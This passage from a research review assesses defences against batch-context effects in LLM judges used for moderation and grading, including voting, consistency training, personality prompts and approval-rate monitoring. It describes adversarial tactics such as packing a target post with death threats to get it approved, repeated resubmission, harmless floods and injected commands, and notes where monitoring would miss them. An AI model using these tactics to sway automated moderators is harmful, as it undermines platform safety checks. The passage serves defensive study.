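Another defence is to judge each item several times and take the majority verdict. Xie and Alanwar tested this in two ways on the harm and grading tasks, using the five smaller models.

The researchers first kept each batch together and changed the order of its items. They divided the items into batches in two different ways, had the models judge each batch in several orders, and took the majority verdict on each item. They then counted how often an item's majority verdict still differed between its two batches.

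| Orders per batch | Share of the original flips that remained |
|---|---|
| 3 | 71–76% |
| 5 | 60–69% |
| 9 | 52–60% |

More than half of the flips survived nine votes, partly because a majority vote ignores how close each score was to the cut-off and so removes random variation slowly. In the threshold model, nine votes would leave 42–45% of flips even if it made no difference which items shared the batch. Averaging the scores instead would leave 34–37%.

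The rest remains because every reordered batch contains the same items, and this is the part that benefits an adversary. If the gold post shares a prompt with 24 death threats, all nine orders contain them, and voting can't cancel whatever combined effect they have. According to the threshold model, voting over more orders would never bring flips below 4.5–8.9% of items.

Xie and Alanwar then put each item in fifteen independent random batches, which also changed its neighbours. The majority verdict across the fifteen still differed from the single-item verdict for 8.4–17.8% of items, compared with 10.9–19.8% for one batch, a reduction of only about a fifth for fifteen times the work.

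Voting over batches converges on the verdict the model gives in most batches, which can differ from the verdict it gives when it judges the item alone. Suppose the model removes a post when it judges the post alone but approves it in 60% of random batches. A majority vote over fifteen batches approves the post 79% of the time, so voting makes the verdict more consistent but also more likely to differ from the isolated one.

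Most of this disagreement was specific to individual items. When the researchers adjusted the cut-off so that batches and single prompts gave the same number of positive verdicts, the majority verdict of fifteen still differed on 7.9–13.5% of items.

Xie and Alanwar came closer to testing voting against an adversary in their earlier study of 144 borderline comments with chosen neighbours. They averaged the results of six batches, using three slots and two sets of neighbours. For four of the models, 10–24% of the decisions still differed from those made when the comments were reviewed alone.

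Voting is more useful against resubmission. If a post has a 10% chance of passing in each independent batch, its chance of winning a majority of three is 2.8%. Over ten attempts, the chance of at least one approval falls from 65% to 25%. With fifteen votes per attempt, that chance is about 0.03%. Voting raises the chance of approval for posts that pass in more than half of all batches.

Voting uses too many tokens to be practical in most cases. In the worked example, three votes with cached batches already use 324 tokens per item, more than the 300 for isolation.

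These results don't show that single-item verdicts are correct. When the single-item verdict and the majority of fifteen disagreed, the majority matched the human label more than half the time in four of the ten combinations of model and task, with a high of 83%. After the cut-off adjustment, single-item verdicts differed from the majority verdict about as often as verdicts from one random batch (10.4% against 11.0%). Judging an item alone is another context with its own errors, but it has a security advantage because no other submitter can change that context.

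### Training for consistency across orders

Operators who train their own models can try to reduce the effect of order in the model itself. Frohmann and colleagues had a model score the same documents in two random orders and penalised it when a document's two scores differed. If s₁ and s₂ are those scores and y is the target score, the model learns to minimise the average over all documents of

(s₁ − y)² + λ(s₁ − s₂)²/4,

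where λ sets how much consistency counts. The training needs both terms. Without the penalty it is ordinary training, and without the target the model could score perfectly by giving every document the same score.

This produced the most stable of the five trained versions, with an overlap of 0.84. The untrained model had an overlap of 0.44 with one order and 0.71 when the researchers averaged its scores over ten orders. One pass of the trained model was therefore more consistent than ten passes of the untrained one. The extra computation comes during training, where each step takes about twice as long.

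Consistency improved less on other tasks. When another model used the top documents to answer questions, its answer changed between two orders 12.5% of the time, down from 17.7% with ordinary training. When the scorer picked one good and one bad response as training examples for another model, the pair changed 66% of the time, down from 87%.

The penalty targets only part of what an adversary could use. It compares two orders of the same documents, so it does not penalise any influence that neighbouring documents have in every order. Some of the benefit carried over when the researchers replaced documents in the pool, a change the training had not included. Instability under that change was 0.031, compared with 0.099 after ordinary training, on an index where 0 means identical rankings and 0.5 means unrelated ones.

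Frohmann and colleagues tested random orders and say their figures describe typical cases, not the worst ones. Training that lowers average instability does not necessarily lower it in the worst case, which is what an adversary looks for.

### Personality prompts and other changes to the prompt

Chen and colleagues' 2025 follow-up used personality prompts with a high and a low version of each of five traits, such as openness and neuroticism, because psychologists have linked some traits to weaker priming in people. For three of the ten personalities, the table shows how many of the eight settings had less threshold priming with the prompt.

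| Personality | GPT-3.5 | Llama 3 70B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low neuroticism | 6 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| High openness | 2 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| High agreeableness | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

High agreeableness reduced the gap every time in both Llama models but never in GPT-3.5, so an operator couldn't rely on a prompt that worked on one model to work on another. A reduction in six out of eight settings is also weak evidence, because a prompt with no effect would reduce the gap at least that often about 14% of the time if the settings were independent. The researchers also tried ten personalities on three models, which made it more likely that at least one would reach six by chance.

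Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't address accuracy. A model that gave every passage the same score would have no gap and look like a complete success.

Two simpler changes to the prompt also failed to eliminate the influence of neighbouring comments. In a study of 144 borderline comments, Xie and Alanwar removed a phrase telling the model to read each comment in context, and separately repeated the target comment inside the question.

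Lowering the temperature makes a model's word choice less random, but it didn't help in Temkit's small test with GPT-4.1 Nano on code. The average score after mostly negative histories was −0.28 at temperatures of 0.3 and 0.7, and −0.11 at 1.0, a difference that could be due to chance.

### Monitoring approval rates

Temkit recommends tracking the ratio of approvals to rejections and treating a large departure from the usual ratio as a warning. The paper doesn't test this. How well it would work depends on what the adversary submits and on the scale at which the operator measures the ratio.

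An attack on one post doesn't show up in the removal total for a whole queue. If a platform removes 2.7% of 10,000 posts, it removes 270 on average, and the number varies by about 16 by chance. Adding 24 blatantly bad posts raises it to 294, which wouldn't stand out, and the one extra approval the attacker wants is far too small a change to notice.

Removal counts for individual prompts are more revealing. With random batches of 25 and the same removal rate, about one batch in 2,000 would have five or more removals by chance, so a batch with 24 would clearly stand out. At forty posts a second, an alarm set at five removals would go off by chance about 70 times a day, and the operator could review those batches again one post at a time.

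A flood of harmless posts wouldn't trigger such an alarm, because about half of ordinary batches contain no removals. To detect that kind of influence, an operator has to compare verdicts instead of counting them. Xie and Alanwar recommend measuring how many decisions differ between batches and single-item review, and between two random sets of batches. This requires no human labels, so an operator could run it continuously on a small sample. It would show how exposed the queue is, but a 1% sample would have only a 1% chance of catching any particular changed verdict.

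### The defences compared

Little of this work involved an adversary, as the last column of the table shows. Researchers tested only two defences against deliberate attacks, and these were aimed at false descriptions and injected commands, not at priming or dilution.

| Defence | What it removes | What it leaves | Cost | Tested against an adversary? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One item per prompt | All influence from other items in the prompt | Stored memory, the item's own framing, small server effects | 300 tokens per item instead of 108–180 in the worked example | Not against planned sequences; false descriptions still worked |
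| Attention mask | The same, if it also covers the verdicts | The same | Control over the model, and possibly lower quality | No |
| Batch-invariant kernels | Server effects, in one small test | Everything in the prompt | Control over the server | No |
| Shuffling | Planned order and timing | The adversary's share of the queue, and random variation | Delay while the pool fills | No |
| Limits per submitter | A large share held by a few accounts | Adversaries with many accounts | Obstacles for honest heavy users | No |
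| Balanced order | Long runs of one verdict | A clear average shift in Temkit's test | A prediction for every item | No |
| Voting over nine orders | 40–48% of flips between random batches | The combined effect of the neighbours | Nine times the batch cost | No |
| Voting over fifteen batches | About a fifth of the disagreement with single-item verdicts | Consistent effects of batching, and the adversary's share | Fifteen times the batch cost | Partly, with six batches and neighbours the researchers chose |
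| Order-consistency training | Much of the effect of order | Effects that are the same in every order | A training run | No, only random orders |
| Personality prompts | Unclear | Unclear | A few extra tokens | No |
| Monitoring approval rates | Nothing directly, but it can reveal a flood of bad items | Harmless floods and single changed verdicts | Repeat reviews after alarms | No |
| Removing the submitter's descriptions | False claims about the item | Influence from other items | Loss of honest explanations | Yes, by Alexopoulos and colleagues |
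| Telling the model to treat items separately | Nearly all injected commands with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, far fewer with other models | Priming and dilution | A few extra tokens | Yes, by Yue and Yao, against commands |
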